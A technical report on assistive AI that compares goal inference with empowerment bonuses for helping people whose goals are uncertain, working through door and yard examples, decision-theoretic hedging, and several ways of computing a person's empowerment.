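# Empowerment bonuses as a fallback when an assistant is unsure of a person's goal

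## What problem is an empowerment bonus meant to solve?

An AI assistant that does not know what a person wants can still help, either by working out the person's goal from their actions and helping with it, or by widening the range of things they are able to do and leaving the choice of goal to them. An empowerment bonus is a term in the assistant's objective that rewards it for widening that range. This report covers designs that use the bonus as a fallback, giving it a large weight while the person's goal is unclear and less weight as the goal becomes clear.

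*AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways a robot could help a person who wants to go through a door. The robot operates four doors, A to D, and the person wants to go through C. In the first approach, the robot tries to infer the goal, mistakenly settles on B and opens only that door, so the person can't get where they were going. In the second, the robot doesn't guess the goal. It works out which doors would give the person somewhere new to go and opens B and C, so the person can go through either. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

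This is a drawing, not an experiment, and two of the paper's reviewers found it hard to follow, according to the reports published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020). It also somewhat favors empowerment, because the robot that guesses B acts as if its guess were certain. A robot that thought C nearly as likely as B could have opened both doors as a hedge, without any measure of empowerment. But doors A and D show that an open door is useful to the person only if they can get through it and it takes them somewhere they could not already go.

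### The terms

An assistant here is any artificial agent that acts alongside a person to help them, such as a robot arm, a copilot in a flight simulator, or a language model that completes code. A candidate goal is something the assistant thinks the person might be trying to achieve, such as reaching the room behind door B. Goal inference means using the person's actions or words to work out which candidate goal they are pursuing.

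That inference produces a goal posterior, the probabilities the assistant gives to the candidate goals after seeing what the person has done. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A person uses a game controller to steer a robot arm that picks items out of a box, and the software keeps a probability for each of six possible targets, starting at one sixth each. When the person looks towards an item or steers the arm towards it, the software raises that item's probability and lowers the others.

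Posterior entropy measures, in bits, how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Two doors at 50% each give one bit, which falls to about 0.47 if evidence shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%. Six equally likely items give about 2.6 bits. Roboticists already use entropy to control how an assistant behaves. In Genua and colleagues' system, the arm follows the person's commands closely while entropy is high, and the software takes over more of the movement as entropy falls. This gives the person direct control of the arm under uncertainty, which is different from giving the assistant a bonus for widening the person's options. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks the person a question only when the expected drop in entropy is worth the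 interruption.

Entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, not whether it is true. A robot that is 99% sure the person wants door B has a posterior entropy of about 0.08 bits, whether the person wants door B or door C.

Human empowerment is how much the person's own actions can determine what happens next. Researchers usually measure it in bits too, but these bits measure something different. When chance plays no role, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person could bring about, so each doubling of that number adds one bit. In the example, opening door C increases the number of outcomes, and opening door D afterwards doesn't change it. The calculation doesn't use the person's goal, so an assistant can do it without knowing what the person intends.

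### When the assistant guesses

Goal inference is fast when it is right, because a robot that knows the person is heading for C can go directly to C and ignore B. In their simulations, Du and colleagues found that goal inference was the best strategy, ahead of empowerment, when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true goal.

However, the method's model of the person and its list of goals can both be wrong. The usual model, called noisily rational, assumes that people usually, but not always, pick actions that serve their goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may pursue their goals badly, may not know what their goals are, and may change their preferences along the way. The list is misspecified if the person's true goal is missing from it. More observation does not fix this, because the assistant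 can only move probability from one wrong goal to another.

A wrong guess can also leave the person worse off than no help at all. In one simulation in *AvE*, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid, and an assistant that cannot see the person's goal can move the blocks. When the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes slid a block on top of it. The simulated person then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so both stayed stuck until the run timed out. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on home assistants, notes a similar pattern in earlier work on household help, where assistants acting on uncertain inferences often did counterproductive things such as undoing goals the person had already finished.

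Current coding assistants have the same problem. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe assistants whose suggestions start out helpful and then begin to implement the wrong functions. A programmer who accepts a large block of code then has to find and repair the part that rests on a false assumption. The assistant could ask first, but Ellis and colleagues argue that questions break the programmer's concentration and can make the help feel like a burden. That objection seems fair for small questions but less so for large ones, where a few seconds of interruption could save an hour of repair.

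### When the assistant does not guess

Empowerment avoids these problems because it doesn't require the assistant to infer a goal. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but it would need to know that they want to go there. It could also move the objects aside, which would let the person walk to the far end or anywhere along the way. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained works on a comparable principle. It writes code that a language model can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. The 18 participants in their study preferred it to a baseline assistant 78% of the time.

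One drawback of an empowerment bonus is slower help. An assistant that clears several routes when the person needs only one spends some of its effort on routes nobody takes. In the grid simulations, people helped by the empowerment method took more steps on average to reach their goals.

The more serious drawback is that the measure contains no goal, so it gives the same credit for influence the person cares about and influence they have no use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example. A person has one of four possible goals, and a board of seven switches has no bearing on any of them. The assistant can either make the switches work and block the routes to the goals, or open the routes and freeze the switches. The interaction lasts three steps. With working switches,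 the person can flip any one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With open routes, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three moments or reach none, which gives only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person can reach none of their goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this environment to produce the failure, so it doesn't show how often a real assistant would meet a similar one. It does show that more empowerment does not always leave a person better able to get what they want. Myers and colleagues observe that a family who choose to have a child have far fewer options for where to go on vacation, and that nobody wants an assistant that stands in the way of having children for that reason. People often want things that rule out other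 options, and an assistant that values only open options will treat that as a loss.

### The proposal to combine them

Goal inference works well when the person's goal is clear, but badly when it is unclear or missing from the assistant's list. Empowerment helps before the assistant knows the goal, but once the goal is clear it is slow at best and may work against the person. To use each where it works well, a hybrid assistant combines the inferred goals and an empowerment bonus in its objective. A mixing weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the bonus counts relative to the inferred goal. In the door example, the bonus would dominate at first, and the robot would open B and C. Once the person had taken several steps towards C, the posterior would favour C, the bonus would fade, and the robot could turn to whatever else would help somebody going through that door.

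Some of these ideas are older than *AvE*. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed three empowerment measures, including one for the human partner, as a formal replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots. They noted that a designer could combine empowerment with explicit task rewards. They also considered adding the three measures together, but asked whether there was any non-arbitrary way to weight them.

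Du and colleagues drew the link to goal inference from the stuck runs on the grid. When a block sits on the goal and the person is standing next to the block, moving it away increases the person's empowerment, so an assistant that switched to the empowerment objective at that moment would clear the goal without learning where it was. They saw this as a reason to study hybrid methods, which they left to future work.

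One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether the researchers had already built such a hybrid. In another of the paper's experiments, a software copilot helped a player land a spacecraft in a video game. The copilot's reward combined an empowerment bonus with a reward for landing at the right site. It could not see the site, but it could see the player's last 20 inputs, and the reviewer suspected that it was inferring the goal from them. The researchers agreed that it probably was, implicitly, but said that it had no explicit set of candidate goals. They wrote that a true combination had yet to be developed, and was worth developing because the strengths of one approach can make up for the weaknesses of the other. The copilot also differed from the hybrid described above in that its empowerment bonus had a fixed coefficient, so the bonus could not fade as the player's intention became clearer.

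One question the proposal leaves open is how to set the mixing weight. Posterior entropy is an obvious candidate because it falls as the goal becomes clear. The weight could also depend on whether a single goal has passed some threshold of probability, or on how much damage a wrong guess would do.

It is also uncertain whether a hybrid of empowerment and goal inference would do better than either method alone, even though each does better under its own conditions. If the assistant switches methods at the wrong time, the person could get slow help from empowerment and then help with the wrong goal. Most published studies compare pure empowerment with pure goal inference, and their results do not apply to a mixture.

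An assistant can also be confident and wrong about the person's goal, for example when its set of possible goals is misspecified. If the weight on the bonus depends on the entropy of the assistant's posterior, it shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, whether or not the assistant is right. The robot that is 99% certain of door B would therefore give the bonus almost no weight and open only B, even though the person is waiting at C.

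## Does an assistant that reasons about its own uncertainty need a bonus at all?

A robot unsure whether to open door B or door C could open both. More generally, an assistant can keep its full posterior over the person's goals and choose the action that does best on average under it. Its help then narrows as evidence comes in. Designers want the same effect from an empowerment bonus that fades, so careful goal inference might make the bonus unnecessary.

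### From the person's actions to a goal posterior

Goal inference starts with a model of how the person acts. For each candidate goal, the assistant gives every action open to the person an action value, which is how well the person can expect to do if they take that action and then carry on towards the goal. The noisily rational model turns these values into probabilities:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × action value)

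The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The assistant scales the results so that the probabilities of all the available actions add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that the model predicts random behavior when β is close to zero, and predicts that the person always takes one of the best actions when β is very large. If the person can step left or right, and β times the difference in value between the two steps is 1.1, they take the better step about 75% of the time. Doubling β raises that to about 90%.

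After seeing an action by the person, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about their goal. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescales the results to add up to one. If an action is three times as likely when the person wants A as when they want B, seeing it triples the odds of A over B.

An assistant should count only the person's own actions as evidence of their goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studies robot arms that a person and a computer steer together. If the software counted the arm's whole movement as evidence, it would include its own contribution and so grow more confident of whatever goal it already rated most likely.

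Even clean evidence can be too weak to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person who wants the first shape always places the side block next, and one who wants the other shape does so half the time. Seeing the side block therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, it still favors that shape afterwards, and nothing the person does can stop the robot from building it. They propose a robot that assumes the person chooses actions partly to signal the goal.

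### Choosing an action under uncertainty

For each action it could take, the assistant calculates the action's value under each goal, multiplies that value by the goal's probability, and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected value, and the assistant takes the action with the highest one.

The following example is invented for illustration. Rubble blocks a person into a yard with two exits, one leading to A and the other to B, and the person wants to reach one of them. The assistant has three choices:

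- It can clear the way to A. This is worth 1 if the person wants A and 0 if they want B, because the rubble ends up sealing the exit to B.
- It can make the mirror move, which clears the way to B and seals A.
- It can clear both exits. This takes longer, so it is worth only 0.8, but it is worth that much whichever goal the person has.

The person can still walk around the yard, and each step towards A is three times as likely if they want A as if they want B. The assistant starts out treating the two goals as equally likely. If p is the probability that the person wants A, clearing only A is worth p, clearing only B is worth 1 − p, and clearing both is worth 0.8.

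| Steps towards A | Probability of A | Clear A only | Clear B only | Clear both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Both |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Both |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | A only |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.80 | A only |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.80 | A only |

The assistant prefers to clear both exits until the probability of A passes 0.8, so it commits to A after two steps. It has no empowerment term, and its commitment threshold follows from the payoffs, so nobody had to choose it. If sealing off the person's goal had a payoff of −1 instead of 0, clearing A alone would be worth 2p − 1. The threshold would then rise to 0.9, and the assistant would wait for a third step before committing.

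However, expected value doesn't always favor keeping options open. If clearing both exits were so slow that it was worth only 0.4, and the person were equally likely to want either exit, the assistant would do better to clear just one.

### Systems that already hedge

Robots were hedging in this way well before 2020. Javdani and colleagues compared their method, which they called hindsight optimization, with "predict-then-act" systems, which wait until they are confident of one goal before helping with it. Their own software scored each possible movement by the cost that would remain for each goal, weighted by the goal's probability.

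In the main user study, 22 people used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food. The predict-then-act system gave no help 69% of the time, because it couldn't identify which bite the person wanted. It took 29.4 seconds on average to predict the bite with confidence. With hindsight optimization, people finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average. Every bite required turning the fork to point downwards, which was the hardest part, so the robot could help with that before it had identified the goal.

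The other results were more mixed. Ten people who used both systems to grasp objects were faster with hindsight optimization but felt less in control. They tended to prefer the slower system, though the difference was not statistically significant. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In a gift-wrapping task, the hedging robot never came within 8 centimeters of the person's hand, but the job took 65.9 seconds on average, compared with 60.6 with predict-then-act, partly because the hedging robot moved more slowly. Hedging also depends on the goals having something in common. When the robot's hand is midway between two objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the method doesn't help until the person shows a preference.

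Later systems applied the same rule to longer tasks and to language. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from what they do and say. A language model estimates how likely the words would be under each possible plan, and CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. In one test, a simulated person in a grid of locked rooms asks CLIPS to open a red door, and there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want. An empowerment bonus could well favor the same door, but CLIPS chooses it because of the probabilities it gives to particular gems.

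Over 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.74, yet it picked the right keys and doors with 97% precision and 97% recall. It often didn't need to be sure of the goal to choose the right help. Plans were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long with the alternative methods, which used only the person's words, only their actions, or a literal reading of the instruction.

When the household assistant *NOPA* is unsure of a person's goal, it favors steps that would help with many possible goals. It keeps up to 20 guesses about the goal, each with a predicted plan, and calculates the share of those plans that include a given step, such as fetching a plate. It multiplies that share by the number of moves it could save the person, then subtracts penalties for its own effort and for disturbing the home. If it knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for,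 it hands the plates over. In 100 simulated test episodes, NOPA sped up the work more than any other method that wasn't told the true goal. An assistant that was told the goal did best, with a speedup of 1.29, meaning that the person took 2.29 times as long working alone as with its help.

One of the methods NOPA beat was an "empowerment" assistant, which drew goals at random from a list of candidates and pursued the step that most of them shared. Because this method relied on candidate goals and never measured the person's influence over what happens next, its poor results are only weak evidence against empowerment in the strict sense.

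Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, provide the most direct comparison between hedging and committing. Their helper fetches keys and opens doors for a simulated actor who is heading for one of two to six possible goals. For each job it could do, it calculates how many steps the job would save under each goal, and weights the savings by the goal probabilities. In 500 layouts, the actor needed about 40 steps alone, and the helpers saved the following on average:

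| Helper | Average steps saved |
|---|---|
| Weights savings by current goal probabilities | 13.71 |
| Commits once a goal passes a threshold | 12.03 |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.14 |
| Commits to the likeliest goal after six actions | 9.93 |

The helper that treated all goals as equally likely, without trying to infer the right one, achieved about three-quarters of the best helper's savings. The helper that committed to a goal after six actions did slightly worse.

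The threshold helper may have done badly because its threshold was so low. It committed to a goal once that goal's probability was 5 percentage points above an even split, or about 22% with six goals, and it never reconsidered. Even so, it was marginally ahead with only two goals. Shen and colleagues also tested actors who sometimes moved at random. When 40% of decisions were random, actors took 64.1 steps with the threshold helper and 65.4 with Shen and colleagues' method, even though the paper describes that method as the best at every noise level.

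### Why the bonus might be redundant

All of these systems can keep a person's options open without an empowerment term, which suggests an objection to the hybrid assistant. Suppose that the assistant's list of goals contains the true one, its probabilities and values are accurate, its model of the person is right, and it plans perfectly. The action with the highest expected value is then, by definition, the best it can do for the person on average. An empowerment bonus either leaves that action unchanged or replaces it with one that is no better on average and usually worse. A person may also value having choices for their own sake, but a correct model would already include that in the values.

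In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved a limit on how many unhelpful offers an assistant makes without a bonus. They considered assistants whose help never does harm, such as one that opens doors for somebody walking through a grid, and people who accept help whenever it suits their goal. The assistant offers the help most likely to suit the goals that the person's actions have not yet ruled out. On average, the number of unhelpful offers is no greater than the entropy, in bits, of the initial goal probabilities. For six equally likely goals, that is at most about 2.6. The limit holds because each unhelpful offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability.

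If the assistant starts with the wrong goal probabilities, the limit rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far those probabilities are from the true ones. This divergence is infinite if the assistant gives zero probability to a goal the person might have, so the guarantee still holds when the assistant misjudges how common each goal is, but not when a goal is missing from its list.

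The case for a bonus therefore has to rest on mistakes in the assistant's set of candidate goals, its model of the person, or the approximations it uses to plan.

### The cost of approximate planning

Approximations are hard to avoid. To plan perfectly, an assistant would have to consider every way its beliefs might change after each future action, a problem known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even when the assistant can see everything except the person's goal. PSPACE-complete problems are widely thought to have no efficient general solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that when an assistant works with a person repeatedly, guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible joint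 performance is computationally intractable.

Hindsight optimization and CLIPS both use a common shortcut called QMDP. For each goal, the assistant calculates the value of an action as if it would know the goal for certain from the next step on. It then averages these values using the current goal probabilities. This is much easier than full planning, but it gives the assistant no reason to seek information, such as by asking a question, because the calculation assumes the assistant will know the goal at the next step anyway.

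In the yard example, suppose the odds are even and the person is standing still, so watching them reveals nothing. The assistant can now also ask which goal the person wants, which subtracts 0.1 from its total, or wait one step, which subtracts 0.05. If it asks, it can then clear the right exit, for a total of 0.9. If it waits, it learns nothing and can still only clear both exits, for a total of 0.75. Asking is the best choice. But QMDP treats the goal as known after either action, so it values waiting at 0.95 and asking at 0.9. An assistant using QMDP therefore waits, and if the person still doesn't move, it makes the same calculation and waits again.

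Fern and colleagues observed that QMDP often favors doing nothing when the goal is very unclear. A large enough empowerment bonus could help here by getting the assistant to clear both exits, which is worth 0.8, more than waiting but less than asking.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the person reveals the goal without being asked. Javdani and colleagues defended the shortcut by arguing that a person steering a robot arm constantly provides evidence about the goal. Fern and colleagues tested deeper planning with simulated users. In their door-opening task, looking three steps ahead raised the share of user actions saved from 54% to 62%, but computing each action took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In a cooking task, deeper planning made almost no difference.

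An assistant that takes written requests has less evidence of the person's goal, because it may have to act on one ambiguous sentence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a method called REVOIR. Before asking a question, the assistant simulates the answers it might get and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a household planning benchmark with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

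REVOIR values a question by its effect on the task, not by how much it reduces entropy. In the yard, a question that moved the probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25 would reduce entropy by about 0.19 bits, but it would be worthless because the assistant would clear both exits whatever the answer. Estimating the value of information corrects this kind of planning error more directly than an empowerment bonus does, at least when the person is available to answer.

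Better planning can't help with a goal the assistant has never considered. Suppose the yard has a third exit, leading to C, and the person wants C. An assistant that considers only A and B sees no benefit in clearing the third exit, and asking "A or B?" may not reveal the mistake. An empowerment bonus would give it a reason to clear that exit, because doing so adds a place the person could go. The bonus could also help when the assistant misreads the person's actions, although the assistant would still need an accurate model of what the person can do.

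## How is a person's empowerment computed?

To compare clearing the yard's third exit with other kinds of help, the assistant needs to calculate how much clearing it would empower the person. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in how much the assistant has to know about the person.

### Channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) that an agent's influence could be measured with a tool from communication theory. In that theory, a sender puts a signal into a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, and a receiver tries to work out what the signal was. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the signal, the world as the channel, and the agent's later sensor reading as the received message. The actions had a lot of influence if the reading shows which ones the agent took, and none if the reading is the same whatever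 the agent does.

Mutual information measures this in bits:

I(actions; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | actions)

H is entropy, here of outcomes instead of goals. H(outcome) measures how varied the outcomes are, and H(outcome | actions) measures the variety that remains due to chance once the actions are known. The difference is the variety that the actions account for.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any mix of action sequences could produce:

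empowerment = maximum of I(actions; outcome) over all mixes of action sequences

This maximum is the channel capacity, and it measures what a person could bring about, not what they do. *Empowerment*, a survey of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

When chance plays no role, H(outcome | actions) is zero, and H(outcome) is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. Capacity is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, which is 2 bits for a person who can reach 4 cells of a grid and 3 bits for one who can reach 8. Adding 4 cells for a person who can already reach 100 adds only about 0.06 bits, so an assistant that maximizes this measure gains most by helping people who have few options.

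*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second 2005 paper by the same researchers, works through the case of an agent on an endless grid. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, so it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore about 5.9 bits. A nearby box that the agent can't move lowers this slightly by blocking some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. However, a pushable box adds nothing if the agent can't perceive where the box is.

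Assistants in later work usually measure the person's effect on the state of the world, not on what the person perceives, so a change the person never notices can count. Designers also have to choose whether to count final states or whole histories. The board of seven switches described earlier gives 9 bits if histories count, but 6 bits if final settings count, because the person can reach only 64 different settings in three steps. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the general definition leaves several such choices open and that these choices can affect the result.

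A person's empowerment is lower when the outcomes of their actions depend partly on chance. Suppose a person has two buttons that send a cart left or right, and the cart goes the chosen way 90% of the time. Their empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked. If the cart goes the chosen way only half the time, their empowerment is zero, even though the cart still sometimes goes left and sometimes right.

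For small problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm calculates capacity by repeatedly adjusting the mix of action sequences. It needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence, and with five actions and ten steps there are nearly ten million sequences. Du and colleagues point out that the method doesn't scale to long time horizons or large numbers of states and actions, and that the sampling methods that replace it were too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a real person.

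### Counting or measuring the spread of end states

One shortcut is to simulate possible futures and count the distinct outcomes. In grid simulations, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible trajectories from the current state, counted the distinct final arrangements of the blocks and the person, and took the logarithm of that count. The assistant assumed only that the person could step into any free neighboring cell.

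Counting end states works here because nothing on the grid happens by chance. When outcomes are partly random, it can overstate a person's influence. The cart that ignores the buttons half the time still has two end states, so counting gives the person 1 bit of empowerment even though they have no control. Sampling can also miss outcomes that only a few action sequences reach.

Counting distinct final positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every simulated trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. For the spacecraft-landing game, Du and colleagues instead simulated 10 random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the craft's final positions as a proxy for empowerment. A wider spread gave a larger empowerment bonus.

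The proxy assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. If H(outcome | actions) is the same in every state, then the states with the most varied outcomes are also the ones where actions matter most, and the assistant can ignore chance when it compares them. When noise differs between states, the proxy can rank them wrongly. The following numbers are invented for illustration and assume that both the noise and the effect of the actions follow a bell curve:

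| Place | Variance due to the person | Variance due to wind | Variance proxy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Windy | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.08 bits |

An assistant using the proxy would steer the person into the wind, where they have almost no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while capacity depends on how many there are. A person who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, and their end positions have a variance of 25. A person who can reach every whole number from 1 to 8 has 3 bits, but a variance of only 5.25.

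Du and colleagues checked the proxy against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright. They left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work. In their grid simulations, people took longer to reach their goals with the proxy than with the count. The proxy seems reasonable for a lander whose main danger is losing control, but it is weak evidence about empowerment in general.

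### Learning influence from what people do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces capacity with effective empowerment, which is mutual information under the person's actual behavior. Myers and colleagues measure how much the person's current action affects the state at a random later time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead that time is, about ten steps on average when γ = 0.9. The assistant's objective adds up this influence over the whole interaction, giving later steps less weight.

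Effective empowerment isn't calculated from the best possible mix of actions, so options that people never use add nothing to it. In the seven-switch example, people pursuing one of the four goals have no reason to touch the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a similar measure of realized influence for people whose four goals are equally common. This measure is zero when only the switches work and 2 bits when the routes are open, whereas capacity is higher with the switches.

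The measure also has the drawback of falling when people become predictable. Suppose the exits to A and B are both clear. Effective empowerment is 1 bit if people go each way half the time, about 0.47 bits if 90% go to A, and zero if everybody goes to A. The yard is the same in all three cases, and everyone gets where they want to go. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that rational people who pursue a fixed goal tend to act predictably, while generating the most information requires acting at random. The result therefore depends on whether the assistant learns from one person with a settled goal or from many people with different goals.

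To estimate effective empowerment without a model of the world, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to produce three representations, which are lists of numbers:

- φ encodes what is likely to happen later, given the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′ encodes what is likely to happen later, given only the current state and the assistant's action.
- ψ encodes a future state.

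The networks learn contrastively from batches of recorded moments, each paired with a state that came later. They learn to give a high score to a moment paired with its own later state, and a low score to the same moment paired with the later states of other moments. The score is the inner product of the two representations, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

After ideal training, the score of φ with ψ is the logarithm of how much likelier the future state is, given both actions, than it is in general. The score of φ′ with ψ is the same thing without the person's action. When the assistant subtracts one from the other, the general likelihood of the future state cancels out:

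reward = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [ P(future state | state, both actions) / P(future state | state, assistant's action) ]

A constant may remain, but it doesn't change which behavior is best. The reward is 2 bits if the person's action made the future state four times as likely, and zero if the action made no difference. The average of this reward over many actions and futures equals the mutual information.

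The assistant then uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to find behavior that earns as much of this reward as possible over time. It cycles through collecting experience with the person, updating the representations and updating its behavior. Myers and colleagues found that an assistant trained to choose whatever was most empowering at each step did far worse than one that also valued influence later on. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which may be hard outside a simulation.

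The coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues, which writes the predictable parts of a program, uses a simpler estimate. It sets γ to zero and relies on an action carrying no more information about the future than the action's entropy. If a language model gives the programmer's next piece of text a probability of 90%, the estimate is about 0.15 bits. If the probability is 1 in 16, the estimate is 4 bits. The estimate is only an upper limit, because the wording of a comment, for example, may be hard to predict and still have no effect on the program.

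Mutual information can also reveal harm to other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares a bystander's influence with and without a trained assistant and counts any drop as disempowerment.

### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues proved a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

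Here β is the rationality parameter, e is about 2.72, and average reward is how well the person does across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives a minimum for average reward. If β is 5, average reward is at least 0.27 when effective empowerment is 0.25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and at least 0.54 when it is 1 nat.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

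- The person is noisily rational.
- The person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so no state is more likely than another to be what they want.
- Every state can be reached from the starting point.
- γ is close enough to 1, which means that the measure looks far into the future.

The assumption about uniform rewards matters most for a hybrid assistant. It is reasonable when the assistant knows nothing about what the person wants, but poor after two steps towards A have raised the probability of A to 90%. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of rewards need a correction term that favors likelier states. The theorem therefore supports effective empowerment when the assistant doesn't know the person's goal, but provides little evidence for or against it once some goals are much likelier than others.

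A uniform distribution over goals is a strong assumption, even when the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. Seven switches have 128 possible settings, and the theorem assumes the person is equally likely to want each one. That may be far from true of real people, who rarely care about most details of the world.

The result is also only a lower limit, so an assistant could double the guaranteed minimum without changing the person's actual reward, which may already have been well above it. The limit is lower for more rational people because their actions carry more information for the same reward, so a given amount of information guarantees less reward.

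### Measuring the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August, argue that power should mean being able to attain goals. Their measure starts from a list of goals the person might have, each defined as a set of states in which the goal is met. For each goal, the robot calculates the person's goal-attainment capability, C:

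- C = 1 if the goal is already met.
- C = 0 if the interaction has ended without the goal being met.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C in the next state.

The average covers everything that could happen next if the person pursued that goal, given how the robot and any other people behave. The capability C is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal, discounted for delay. Suppose a person is two steps from door C and γ is 0.9. If both steps are certain to succeed, their capability for that goal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the first step instead has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, their capability is about 0.41.

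Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

individual power = log2 (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

If a person can reach any of four goals immediately and with certainty, their individual power is 2 bits, the same as capacity. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favors reliability. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals, and a second person can reach two of the goals with certainty but cannot reach the other two. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first has 0 bits and the second still has 1.

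Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions they think a measure of power should satisfy. One condition is that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2, partly because it creates a symmetry in which a person who can choose freely among four outcomes has +2 bits, and a person who gets one of the four at random, whatever they do, has −2. This symmetry is mathematically neat, but it doesn't show that people value reliability to that degree.

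Unlike capacity, individual power takes people's mistakes into account. Suppose a robot can offer a noisily rational person any number of options, each of which achieves a different goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the formula gives:

| Options | Capacity (bits) | Chance of picking the intended option | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 28% | 0.65 |

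Capacity keeps rising as the robot adds options, because the calculation assumes the person can carry out any choice perfectly. Individual power peaks at six options and then falls. How realistic this peak is depends on the model of the person. The model here assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which makes long menus look worse than they would be if the options were well organized.

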